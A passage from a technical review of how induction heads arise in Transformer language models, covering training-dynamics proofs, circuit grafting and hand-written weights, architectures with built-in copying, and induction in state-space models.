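which is approximately the natural logarithm of N. When the current token is A, attending to positions where A is over-represented means attending to tokens that often follow A.

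These effects are properties of the data as a whole, so leaving the plateau doesn't depend on a random fluctuation. Once β and δ are large enough, softmax sharpens the attention and the loss drops sharply.

Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the second-to-last token of each sequence with a fresh random one, which removes the tendency to return. Their theory predicts that β should still grow in proportion to time, but that δ should now grow with the square of time, because δ can only grow once β has grown. Both predictions held, and the induction head still formed.

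The analysis suggests that the detour through single-token counts helps the induction circuit form as well as hindering it. Most of the initial gradient on δ comes through a path that sends the first layer's average straight to the output. This path helps the previous-token head begin to form, although it belongs to the single-token solution and plays no role in the finished induction circuit.

### How the wait depends on length

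For long sequences, Gibson and colleagues predict a much shorter time to form an induction head than Muşat and colleagues do. If only the last prediction counts toward the loss, Gibson and colleagues expect the time to be proportional to N / log N, where N is the sequence length in tokens. Going from 512 to 1,024 tokens would then multiply the time by about 1.8, while Muşat and colleagues expect doubling the number of pairs in the item-label task to multiply it by 4.

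The difference comes from how often the answer appears. In the item-label task, only one position in the list holds the correct label, and it contributes a signal of about 1/N × 1/N. In a long sequence with ten symbols, useful evidence is spread over the whole sequence. Position i contributes about 1/N × 1/i, which sums to about (log N)/N over all positions.

If the network has to predict every token, as language models do, the time grows even more slowly, in proportion to N / (log N)², so the same doubling multiplies it by about 1.6. The prediction matched experiments with plain gradient descent and simple relative position encoding, but it doesn't cover more sophisticated optimisers or position encodings.

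In language models, the trend reverses. According to the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, doubling the context length cuts the number of weight updates before induction heads appear by about 35%. One likely reason is that a longer text contains more repetition and more predictions to learn from at each update, while a longer list in the item-label task still has only one answer to predict. The quadratic bound applies to that task and shouldn't be used to estimate when induction heads will form in a language model.

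### Proofs that train one part at a time

Because the circuit's parts depend on each other, earlier proofs assume they are trained in stages. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it means the researcher chooses the order and usually supplies something the network would otherwise have to learn.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings, the value matrices of both heads and the output matrix of the previous-token head at their random starting values. This left three matrices to train: one for copying, one for matching and one for attention to the previous token. They proved that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each, in that order, is enough to produce an induction head.

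Their experiments suggest that the order isn't arbitrary. The copying matrix could learn on its own while attention was still spread evenly, but training the two attention matrices achieved nothing until the copying matrix had learned. Matching was also easier to learn before previous-token attention than after it. This order agrees with the one Muşat and colleagues proved without imposing stages.

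Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, trained the previous-token layer first. Their network starts with copying already in place and a small preference for matching identical tokens, so this layer has a signal to learn from at the first step. That starting point explains the apparent conflict with the other results.

The proof also shows why the layer learns to attend to the previous token instead of an earlier one. The gradient for attending to a position depends on how informative that position is about the current token. In a Markov chain, information about the past reaches the current token only through the one before it, so no earlier token can be more informative. In a two-symbol chain that stays on the same symbol 90% of the time, the gradient is proportional to 0.64 for attending one position back, 0.51 for two and 0.41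 for three. Attention to the previous token therefore grows fastest, and softmax amplifies the difference until that token receives nearly all of the attention.

Nichani and colleagues followed this process to the end of training. They proved that the loss approaches the best possible value as sequences get longer, and that the trained network also works on chains unlike those in its training data. But they trained only two blocks of weights and fixed the rest at the values seen in a finished network.

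*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to chains in which a token depends on several earlier ones. Its network has a feed-forward layer (MLP) and multiple heads in the first layer. During training, the feed-forward layer first learns which earlier tokens to use, then the first-layer heads sharpen, and finally the matching in the second layer strengthens.

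This proof does little to explain where previous-token heads come from, because it assumes the heads start close to their final state. Chen and colleagues assume that each head already attends most to its own target, such as the token one or two positions back. They describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but the condition is much stronger than that. With three heads, each must start with at least 98.9% of its attention on its target.

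| Proof | Supplied before training | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| *Birth of a Transformer* | Random embeddings and value matrices that never change | Copying, matching, previous-token attention |
| Edelman and colleagues | Copying | Mainly matching, then previous-token attention |
| Nichani and colleagues | Copying, and a small preference for correct matches | Previous-token attention, stronger matching |
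| Chen and colleagues | Copying, weak matching, and heads that already attend to their targets | Choice of tokens, sharper attention, stronger matching |

Chen and colleagues also found that their three parts learn at very different speeds, which suggests that similar stages would appear without anyone imposing them. They observed this when they trained all the parts together, but their proof covers only training in separate stages.

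### From small networks to language models

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these restrictions. It analyses attention networks with any number of layers and heads, on a family of tasks that includes the item-label task, longer matches and chains of look-ups. The tasks must be symmetric under relabelling rather than rotation, meaning that consistently exchanging certain tokens leaves the task unchanged. For these tasks, the paper proves that there is a small set of weight settings that training never leaves once it is there.

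Random starting weights normally lie outside this set. In experiments, training moved the weights towards it, but Musat and colleagues haven't proved that it must. They also used the set to study how starting weights determine which competing circuit forms.

The zero-initialization result is the most directly relevant of these results to whether induction heads are built in. When every weight starts at zero, the network contains no trace of induction and no part of it has a chance advantage from random initialization, yet gradient descent still builds the circuit. This counts against the idea that training needs a partly formed induction head in the starting weights.

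The architecture does contribute an inductive bias, which is the third sense of "built in". Untrained attention averages over the context, and no position can attend to later ones. Together, these two fixed features of the design make an item slightly more prominent at its own label than at later labels, which gives matching its first signal.

Whether induction heads form and last also depends on how varied the training data is. When Gibson and colleagues trained networks on fewer than about 94 different chains, the networks generally memorised the chains instead of forming induction heads. With somewhat more chains, induction heads formed, but memorisation replaced them if training continued long enough.

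No existing proof covers a full-scale language model, in which dozens of layers with MLPs learn together from random weights on real text. The order of events could easily differ there. In the item-label task, a previous-token head is useful only for induction, so it can't form until a later head begins to match. In a language model it also has other uses, so it could form earlier.

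## Experiments that transplant the circuit or write it in by hand

If training writes induction heads into the weights, a researcher should be able to put them there directly instead of waiting for them to form. Fittschen and colleagues did this both by copying an induction circuit from a trained model and by working out suitable weights themselves. In both cases, the architecture stayed the same.

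Their experiments have two stages. In the first, a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters, the donor, trains on one collection of text. The researchers then train a new tokenizer and replace the donor's token embeddings and output layer with random ones. This removes everything tied to particular tokens and leaves the body, meaning the attention heads and MLPs. In the second stage, the resulting model trains on English text that the donor never saw. The baseline skips the first stage and starts from random weights.

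Some donors were trained on English, German or Turkish. Others were trained on English with every word replaced by its part of speech, or on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of 64 kinds of brackets in which every opening bracket must be closed. The Shuffle-Dyck donor is a useful control because it is trained but forms no induction heads.

### Where the heads form

Fittschen and colleagues trained each body three times, with different embeddings, data order and tokenizer each time. They then compared which heads had become induction heads:

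| Starting body | Induction heads in all three runs | Induction heads in at least one run | Average Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Parts of speech | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 |

The heads that recur in the last two rows are the donor's induction heads, so the second stage keeps the existing circuit rather than building a new one. The Shuffle-Dyck row shows that a trained body fixes the heads' positions only if it contains the circuit. The parts-of-speech donor was never trained on English words, so its circuit can't depend on knowing any.

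Other studies have compared head positions between runs with different random starting weights, but this comparison reveals less. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's output, so the architecture can't make one more likely than the other to become an induction head. Even if every run is certain to form induction heads, there is therefore no reason to expect them to have the same numbers within a layer in different runs.

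The number and position of these heads differ between training runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports four runs of a two-layer model. Two runs produced one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other two produced two of each. In one run the induction head was head 0 of the second layer, and in another it was head 6. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes and found that even the layer varied. In the smallest model, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

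A fairer comparison ignores the numbers and matches heads by what they attend to. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with up to 50 runs of each. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Across configurations, heads in the middle layers were generally the least repeatable.

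Bali and colleagues used ordinary prompts and didn't single out induction heads, but the English donor's induction heads were also in the middle of its network. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, made heads in the deeper models more repeatable from run to run and barely changed perplexity. How closely two runs agree therefore depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

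### Copying the circuit into a random model

The matching positions show that trained models keep an inherited circuit, but not that the circuit is what helps them. To test this, Fittschen and colleagues used two opposite interventions. Grafting copies part of the English donor into an otherwise random model. Re-drawing gives that same part of the donor new random weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

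They measured the effect by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. After 30 million words of second-stage training, they expressed each model's improvement over the baseline as a share of the full donor's improvement:

| Part of the donor | Share reached when grafted into a random model | Share left when re-drawn in the donor |
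|---|---|---|
| Six randomly chosen heads | −12% | 97% |
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and six randomly chosen heads | 37% | 28% |
| Layer 0 and the two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| Layer 0 and all six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

The six circuit heads are the two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Adding them to layer 0 raises the share by 65 percentage points, while adding six other trained heads from the same layers raises it by 23.

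Layer 0 matters so much because its MLP writes nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads need that vector. To attend one step back regardless of the text, a head needs queries and keys that don't vary with the token, and the vector supplies them. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, the previous-token score of one head fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the prefix-matching score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, both heads kept working.

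The 6% figure comes from re-drawing layer 0 as well as the six heads. Re-drawing only the heads leaves 59% of the head start, probably because the intact layer 0 helps new heads form sooner. The six heads still make a clear difference, since re-drawing layer 0 and six other heads leaves 28%.

A random model given only layer 0 and the previous-token heads got 64% of the head start, without any ready-made induction heads. This fits Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, in which supplying a complete previous-token head made the rest of the circuit form much faster.

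### Writing the circuit by hand

Grafted weights might carry over something about English along with the circuit. Fittschen and colleagues ruled this out by writing the circuit into a random model without copying any weights. They measured statistics of the English donor on random tokens, such as how strongly its heads respond, and built four kinds of components to match. They put each component in the same place as in the donor.

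Three heads in layer 0 attend to the current token and copy it into a fixed 64-dimensional part of the residual stream, where later components can read it. The written versions of these heads put between 45% and 81% of their attention on the current token.

**The constant vector.** The MLP in layer 0 has 2,688 neurons. Each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a function that suppresses negative values. If the two readings look for similar things, the product is positive on average, and if they look for opposite things, it is negative. The donor's neurons write along one shared direction in proportion to how well their readings agree, including the sign. A neuron with agreement ρ therefore contributes roughly

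ρ × ρ = ρ²,

which is never negative. Neurons of both kinds push the same way, and their sum is the constant. Fittschen and colleagues gave each neuron a random agreement and tilted its output to match.

**Previous-token heads.** The model uses rotary encoding, which splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. Some pairs turn quickly and others hardly at all. If queries and keys are otherwise constant, the score depends only on the distance Δ between two positions. The researchers set the eight fastest pairs so that each contributes

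A cos(θ(Δ − 1)),

where A is the pair's strength and θ is the angle it turns per position. This is largest at Δ = 1, the previous token. The slow pairs then subtract the total that the fast pairs reach at Δ = 2. With all eight strengths set to 1 for illustration, the scores are:

| Distance back | Fast pairs alone | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 0 |
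| 3 | 4.3 | −2.6 |

The subtraction matters because the constant vector's strength varies between positions. If it were equally strong everywhere, the subtraction would lower every score by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Without the subtraction, a key two steps back that was 20% stronger than usual would score 8.3, higher than the previous token, but with it that key still scores 0 because both terms grow together. The finished heads put 97% and 99% of their attention on the previous token.

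**Induction heads.** Four later heads do the usual matching using only the slow pairs, so distance has little effect on the match. They then copy the token they attend to into a separate part of the residual stream.

The hand-written induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. After 30 million words, the median perplexity over three runs was 70.5 for the model with the hand-written circuit, 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the random baseline. The hand-written circuit therefore lowered perplexity slightly more than the full donor did.

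This model started with a working matching step but not a complete induction head. Its output layer was still random, so training had to connect the copied vector for C with the logit of C. Learning this connection was the easy part in the clamping experiments too, where the loss fell smoothly once the previous-token head and matching were in place.

The matching circuit can therefore be present in the weights at initialisation, which is the second meaning of "built in", but here only because someone put it there. The drop in perplexity supports the earlier finding that ordinary random weights lack this circuit, since adding it would not have helped a model that already had it.

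Nobody would find these weights by chance, and Fittschen and colleagues studied a trained circuit first rather than deriving them from the architecture alone. The previous-token heads also rely on rotary encoding, so the same method might not work with another position encoding.

### Could better-scaled weights explain the gain?

A trained body might help simply because its weights have a convenient size, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) shows that this is a serious possibility. In one comparison, training first on artificial patterns lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Changing only the scale of the baseline's random embeddings lowered it by 9.0%, and with that change the two methods were indistinguishable.

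Two other studies kept the overall scale of trained weights but destroyed their arrangement. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) shuffled the weights within each layer, which removed the benefit of the first stage. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tried both shuffling the weights and replacing them with random ones of the same mean and variance. Both versions learned a later task somewhat better than an ordinary random start, but much worse than the intact weights. The scale of the weights can therefore explain some of the gain in some experiments, but not all of it.

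The hand-written circuit avoids most of this problem. Fittschen and colleagues added it to random weights while keeping the weights at their usual scale, so the new model differed from the baseline mainly in how its weights were arranged.

Prior training can also make a model worse. Donors trained on only a million words of English, German or Turkish ended up with perplexities 24% to 51% worse than the baseline after 10 or 30 million words of the second stage, and Fittschen and colleagues don't know why.

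### The advantage fades

A ready-made circuit helps only until the baseline learns its own. The table compares the baseline with the donor that trained on 100 million words of English:

| Words of second-stage training | Baseline perplexity | Perplexity with the English donor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,573.5 | 1,296.3 | 18% |
| 3 million | 656.2 | 441.9 | 33% |
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 | 45% |
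| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 | 21% |
| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 | 3% |
| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 | 1% |

Each row comes from separate runs with their own tokenizer, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The researchers tuned the learning rates for the baseline, which may understate the donor's advantage.

The timing suggests that the English donor's lead came from induction. In runs of 100 million words, the lead peaked at about 30% while only that model had induction heads. It then shrank quickly between 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own induction heads.

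The Shuffle-Dyck donor's lead, by contrast, peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any model in that comparison had induction heads. After 300 million words its perplexity was 32.2, better than the English donor's in all three runs. It passed on something other than an induction circuit, apparently something the baseline was slower to learn.

The fading advantage is relevant to the third meaning of "built in", the architecture's inductive bias. Models that started from random weights took somewhat longer to train but performed almost as well in the end, because ordinary training on English produced the same mechanism in them. Like the checkpoint studies, these experiments don't show how much of this is due to the architecture and how much to the data.

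### Which of several possible circuits wins

A typical Transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In principle, any of these pairs could form an induction circuit, with the earlier head passing information about the previous token to the later one. What determines which pair forms one?

Singh and colleagues suggest that heads compete to reduce the loss fastest. When the researchers trained each second-layer head with the others switched off, from the same starting weights, head 3 learned fastest. It also became the strongest head when all eight trained together. But head 1, which was the third slowest when trained alone, was the second to emerge in the full network. The heads affect one another, so their speeds in isolation don't fully predict the result.

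Musat and colleagues studied the competition in a smaller network, with three layers of one head each. Three induction circuits are possible, one for each pair of layers. Across several thousand runs, the researchers varied the starting values of two trainable parameters and started the others at zero. One parameter controlled how strongly layer 2 matched tokens against what layer 1 had written, and the other controlled how strongly layer 3 matched them against what layer 2 had written.

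| Previous-token head | Induction head | When this circuit tended to win |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both values started high |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | The layer 2 value started high |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | The layer 3 value started high |

The middle row is surprising because the value that helps this circuit isn't part of it. The first circuit also needs a high value for a connection it doesn't use. Musat and colleagues explain this by interference between circuits. The first two both use layer 1 as a previous-token head, so they can develop together. The third needs layer 2 as its previous-token head and conflicts with both. A high layer 3 value may therefore help the first circuit indirectly, by strengthening the third, which hinders the second.

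Wherever the third circuit was involved, a slightly different starting value could change which layers ended up doing induction.

Musat and colleagues also describe the induction head as a "winning ticket", a term from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network already contains a small subnetwork able to learn the task by itself. In a two-layer network, they trained only four numbers, three for the induction circuit and one for memorised pairs, and learning went much as it did in the full network. Each number measures the weights along one direction. The task and the fixed parts of the network define these directions, so they exist for every random draw. Training still has to make the numbers large, so the result is not evidence that random weights contain the circuit.

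### Do the starting weights decide or not?

Fittschen and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor the initialisation determines where induction heads form. In the three-layer network, the starting weights decided exactly that. The two results are compatible, because the studies held different things fixed:

| Study | The same in every run | Different between runs | Effect on which heads do induction |
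|---|---|---|---|
| Fittschen and colleagues | Random starting weights of the body | Embeddings, output layer, tokenizer, data order | No overlap between runs |
| Singh and colleagues | All starting weights | Data order | Little or no difference in the results |
| Musat and colleagues | Task, and all but two starting values | Two matching strengths | A different circuit can win |

Fittschen and colleagues changed the embeddings, which are also part of the initialisation, so their result applies only to the random weights in the rest of the model. New embeddings could easily change the outcome, because they alter how well each token matches itself even if the query and key matrices stay the same. A different tokenizer also changes which tokens exist and how often they repeat. Şahin and colleagues kept the original embeddings and did find early signs that particular heads had an advantage.

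The starting weights also mattered unusually much in the three-layer experiment, because Musat and colleagues fixed the embeddings and value matrices and trained only seven numbers. With only three possible circuits and almost nothing else varying, a small initial difference could determine which circuit the model learned. In a 12-layer model learning English, far more factors compete with such a difference.

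Singh and colleagues' result suggests that data order matters less than the embeddings or tokenizer, but it comes from a two-layer network on a simple task. A direct test would train the 127-million-parameter model several times with the same tokenizer and the same initial weights, including the embeddings, and change only the data order. If the same heads became induction heads in every run, the random initial weights would determine which heads do so before training begins.

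Even then, the starting values would determine which heads learn induction, not whether any do. The three-layer network could solve its task only with an induction circuit, so its starting values could only affect which one formed. In the 127-million-parameter model, the random body formed induction heads with each new set of embeddings, but in different places.

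## Architectures with copying built in, and models without attention

Fittschen and colleagues wrote their circuit into the weights by hand, and further training could have erased it. Copying is "built in" in the strict sense when designers put it into the architecture, so that part of it works whatever values the weights take. Several groups have done this.

The earliest designs came before the Transformer. Many language networks of the mid-2010s were recurrent, meaning that they read one token at a time and kept what they had read in a state of fixed size. They had no direct access to earlier tokens and handled rare words badly. Pointer networks, which appeared in 2015, let a network choose a position in its input instead of a word from a vocabulary. By 2017 several groups had combined this pointer with ordinary prediction. One version uses a gate g between 0 and 1:

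p(token) = (1 − g) × p_vocabulary(token) + g × p_pointer(token).

The code turns whichever position the pointer selects into a prediction of the token there, so the model doesn't have to learn that step. Godey and Artzi (2026) say in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that these designs largely fell out of favour when attention-based models took over, because self-attention can already retrieve any earlier token.

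### Supplying the previous token

An induction head needs keys that describe the preceding token, and in a standard Transformer an earlier layer has to provide that information. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by adding one trainable number to each head. If k_j is the ordinary key at position j, the "smeared" key is

k′_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1),

where s lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a query for B scores 10 against B's ordinary key and 0 against any other. From the last token of "A B C A B", the head then gives these scores:

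| Position | Token | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 10 | 5 | 2 |

With s = 1 this is ordinary attention, and the head attends to the two Bs. With s = 0.5 it attends equally to a B and the token after it. With s = 0.2 it puts about 99% of its attention on C, as an induction head should. The architecture links neighbouring tokens, but training still has to find a low s, make each token's query match its own key, and turn the retrieved vector into a prediction.

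One-layer models with smeared keys showed the large improvement in in-context learning that standard one-layer models never show, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. This result tests the third meaning of "built in" and is good evidence that the standard design slows induction down by making the model build the previous-token step itself. Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence weaker for large models, where the change made less difference and other mechanisms may contribute.

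Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values. At the company Baichuan, they gave each head four trainable numbers:

new key = α₁ × current key + α₂ × previous key
new value = β₁ × current value + β₂ × previous value.

Induction pairs the previous token's key with the current token's value, so α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. At position 3 of the example, the head then stores C under the key for B. Xu and colleagues prove that one layer with a single head of this kind can represent an induction function exactly, assuming unlimited precision. The two-layer construction they compare it with needs vectors twice as wide and only approximates the function.

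In a test on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model. Giving the standard model four layers didn't speed it up. The change made no difference when the task was to memorise which token follows a particular pair, so it seems to help induction specifically rather than learning in general.

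It also helped at larger scales. After 500 billion training tokens, a 2.9-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 36.5 for the standard version. After 200 billion tokens, a 19-billion-parameter model gained less, with 38.8 compared with 38.1.

Did training actually use the new connections for induction? Xu and colleagues counted which of the two weights was larger in each of the 2.9-billion-parameter model's 128 sets of keys and values:

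| | Current token's value has the larger weight | Previous token's value has the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Current token's key has the larger weight | 50 | 9 |
| Previous token's key has the larger weight | 17 | 52 |

Only the 17 heads in the lower left cell lean towards the arrangement that induction needs. The starting values were random and independent, so chance would have put about 32 heads in each cell. Training moved most heads towards taking the key and the value from the same token, as ordinary attention does. A model doesn't need many induction heads, so 17 may be enough, but the count shows that building a connection into the code doesn't determine how a head uses it.

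### Short convolutions

A short convolution generalises this mixing to a few neighbouring positions and can go almost anywhere in a network. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, calls his version a Canon layer. It replaces the vector h_t at position t with

h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h_(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h_(t−3),

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the w's are trainable. Using attention to pass information between neighbours, Allen-Zhu remarks, is like shooting a bird with a cannon.

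In a small copying experiment, a one-layer Transformer needed 128-dimensional vectors to copy 500 tokens, presumably because it had to gather most of the text into one position. Adding a Canon layer reduced this to 16 dimensions, as did adding a second attention layer.

Canon layers helped even when their weights were random and never trained. Each entry of the vector has its own weight, so a token contributes a different pattern depending on how far back it is, and later parts of the network can learn to distinguish these patterns. Weighting all the entries of a vector equally could make performance worse. The previous-token step can therefore be built in without training, as long as the network can still tell the positions apart.

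Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, tested Canon layers in models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The layers added at most 0.15% to the parameter count. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers matched the standard model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, after about 30% fewer tokens. These runs also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the reduction reflects both changes. Allen-Zhu didn't count induction heads, and the layers may have helped in other ways, since neighbouring tokens have many uses, such as joining the pieces of a word.

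Designers of much larger models have since adopted the idea. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, applies short convolutions to its keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to its keys. Models like these do not need a separate attention head for the previous-token half of the induction circuit.

### A copy head beside the output layer

Godey and Artzi started from the other end of the circuit. Their Copy-Paste Language Model is a Transformer with a modern pointer next to its usual output layer. The pointer, which they call the Copy-Paste head, reads the final vector at every position. Like an attention head, it uses its own query and key matrices to compute a weight a(t, j) for each position j up to t.

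An attention head would now average some values and leave later layers to turn the result into a prediction. The copy head goes straight to a probability for each token v:

p_copy(v) = the sum of a(t, j) over all positions j where the token is v.

If the head puts 70% of its weight on one C and 20% on another, C gets a probability of 0.9. The code always adds the weights this way, whatever their values, and p_copy always assigns zero probability to tokens absent from the context.

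Two more numbers decide how much the copy head counts. The ordinary output layer has an extra entry for a "copy" token, which the model never actually outputs, and the probability of that entry is the gate c. The copy head can also put weight on a "sink" instead of a real position. If the sink's weight is s, the final prediction is

p(v) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(v) + λ × p_copy(v), with λ = c × (1 − s).

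If c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, then λ = 0.4. When the output layer gives C a probability of 0.1 and the copy head gives it 0.9, the final probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. The gate allows the model to copy from the context, and the sink lets it avoid copying when the context contains nothing suitable.

Training uses only the usual next-token loss, with no separate signal for when or where to copy, and adjusts the gate, the sink and the two matrices together with the rest of the model. For the copy head to find C in "A B C A B", the rest of the network must still write into position 3 that it follows a B. The design builds in the end of the induction circuit, the copying, and leaves the matching to training, whereas smeared keys build in the beginning.

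Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and gave them the usual repeated-sequence test. On sequences of 128 tokens in total, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with a copy head had 4 induction heads (prefix-matching score above 0.3), while the standard models had 13 to 15 out of 768 attention heads.

The models with fewer induction heads copied better. With ordinary full attention, the copy-head model predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, a length within its training context, the standard model had a loss of 13.8 nats, which is worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

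The count covers only the attention heads in the body of the network and excludes the copy head, which does much the same job. The drop from about 14 to 4 therefore means that induction has moved to a different component. This supports the view that training produces induction heads because some component has to do this work, and produces fewer of them when the architecture includes another component that can do it.

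#### Why a built-in copier helps

The benefit seems to come mainly from training, and the size of the vocabulary helps explain why. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the output layer turns vectors of 2,048 numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens, and during training the error signal has to pass back through the same narrow layer. In a 135-million-parameter model, the signal lost over 99% of its magnitude there. The copy head chooses among positions in the context, which are far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary, and it preserved up to 85% of its signal near the start of a text.

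Singh and colleagues suggested that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads by making copying harder to learn, and Godey and Artzi's results fit this suggestion. Godey and Artzi trained 135-million-parameter models on sequences that repeated a single random token. With a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens, the standard model reached 34% accuracy, while the model with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. When they trained on bytes, which need 257 output entries, the copy head did not help.

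They also blocked the copy head's error signal from reaching the rest of the network. The copy head could still train its own matrices, but it had to use vectors that the network had learned for other purposes. Only about a quarter of the improvement remained. The average gate fell from 0.21 to 0.05, so this model hardly used its copy head, even though both models had the same one in their code.

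Adding a copying mechanism to an already trained model was even less useful. Godey and Artzi attached a cache of earlier vectors to their standard models and tuned its weight, but the best value was at most 0.002. Older pointer designs worked well when the model was trained with them from the start. One of these, a gate from 2017, lowered the perplexity of a 135-million-parameter model from 16.34 to 15.94, while the new design reached 15.85.

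### Heads with a fixed attention pattern

A designer can go further and fix where a head attends. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue strings from unfamiliar artificial languages, given other strings from the same language. In an eight-layer Transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 learned to attend to the previous token. The head in layer 5 learned to attend to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, an induction head that matches a longer string.

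They then wrote such heads into the code. A hard-wired n-gram head compares token identities directly and attends equally to every position that follows a match. Its output at position t is

W₁ h_t + W₂ × (average of h_j over the matching positions j).

The head uses no query or key matrices. If it matches a single token, it would score about 1 on the prefix-matching test before training and keep that score whatever the weights are. Of all these designs, this comes closest to strictly built-in induction, but the code guarantees only half of the definition, because the head finds the right token but does nothing with it if W₂ is zero.

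Hard-wired n-gram heads improved recurrent and convolutional networks on the artificial languages. In 340-million-parameter language models, they lowered perplexity on natural text by up to 6.7%. Transformers benefited too, although they can learn such heads in training.

The designs differ in which part of the work they take away from training:

| Design | Supplied by the code | Left to training |
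|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | Attention with no special link between neighbours | Previous-token step, matching, copying |
| Smeared keys, KV shifting | A route from each token to the next position's key | Whether to use the route, matching, copying |
| Canon layers | The last three tokens' vectors | How to read them, matching, copying |
| Copy-Paste head | Conversion of a chosen position into a predicted token | Which position to choose, and when to copy |
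| Hard-wired n-gram head | Which positions to attend to | What to do with the tokens found there |

### Induction without attention

If language models learn induction because text repeats itself, models without standard attention should learn it too. Recurrent designs have returned in recent years because their cost per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The best known are state-space models such as Mamba. A close relative, linear attention, is easier to write down. It keeps a matrix S as its memory, and at each token it adds the product of a value and a key:

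S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ.

To read from the memory, the model multiplies it by a query:

S_t q_t = v₁ (k₁ · q_t) + v₂ (k₂ · q_t) + … + v_t (k_t · q_t).

Values whose keys match the query dominate the result. Practical versions also let old entries fade. To continue "A B … A", the memory must hold B's value under A's key. But B arrives one step after A, so the layer has to compute B's key from the preceding token, A. A standard Transformer solves the same problem with a previous-token head, and a short convolution solves it with little computation.

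*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested which solution different architectures learn. The models read 32 letter-number pairs, in the form "A 2 C 3 F 9", then one of the letters again, and had to give its partner. The researchers replaced that letter in its original pair with a different one, which made the models fail. They then restored the original internal vector at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring the vector at the partner's position brings the answer back, the first layer must have copied information about the letter into that vector, as in a standard induction circuit. If the answer comes back only after restoring the vector at the final position, the first layer alone has found it.

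For models with 256-dimensional vectors, the probability of the correct answer, in percent, was:

| Architecture | Intact | Wrong letter | Restored at the partner | Restored at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
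| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based, a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, learned the same two steps as the Transformer, but with a convolution in place of the previous-token head. Mamba instead appeared to complete the task in one layer, without marking the partner token for the next layer to use.

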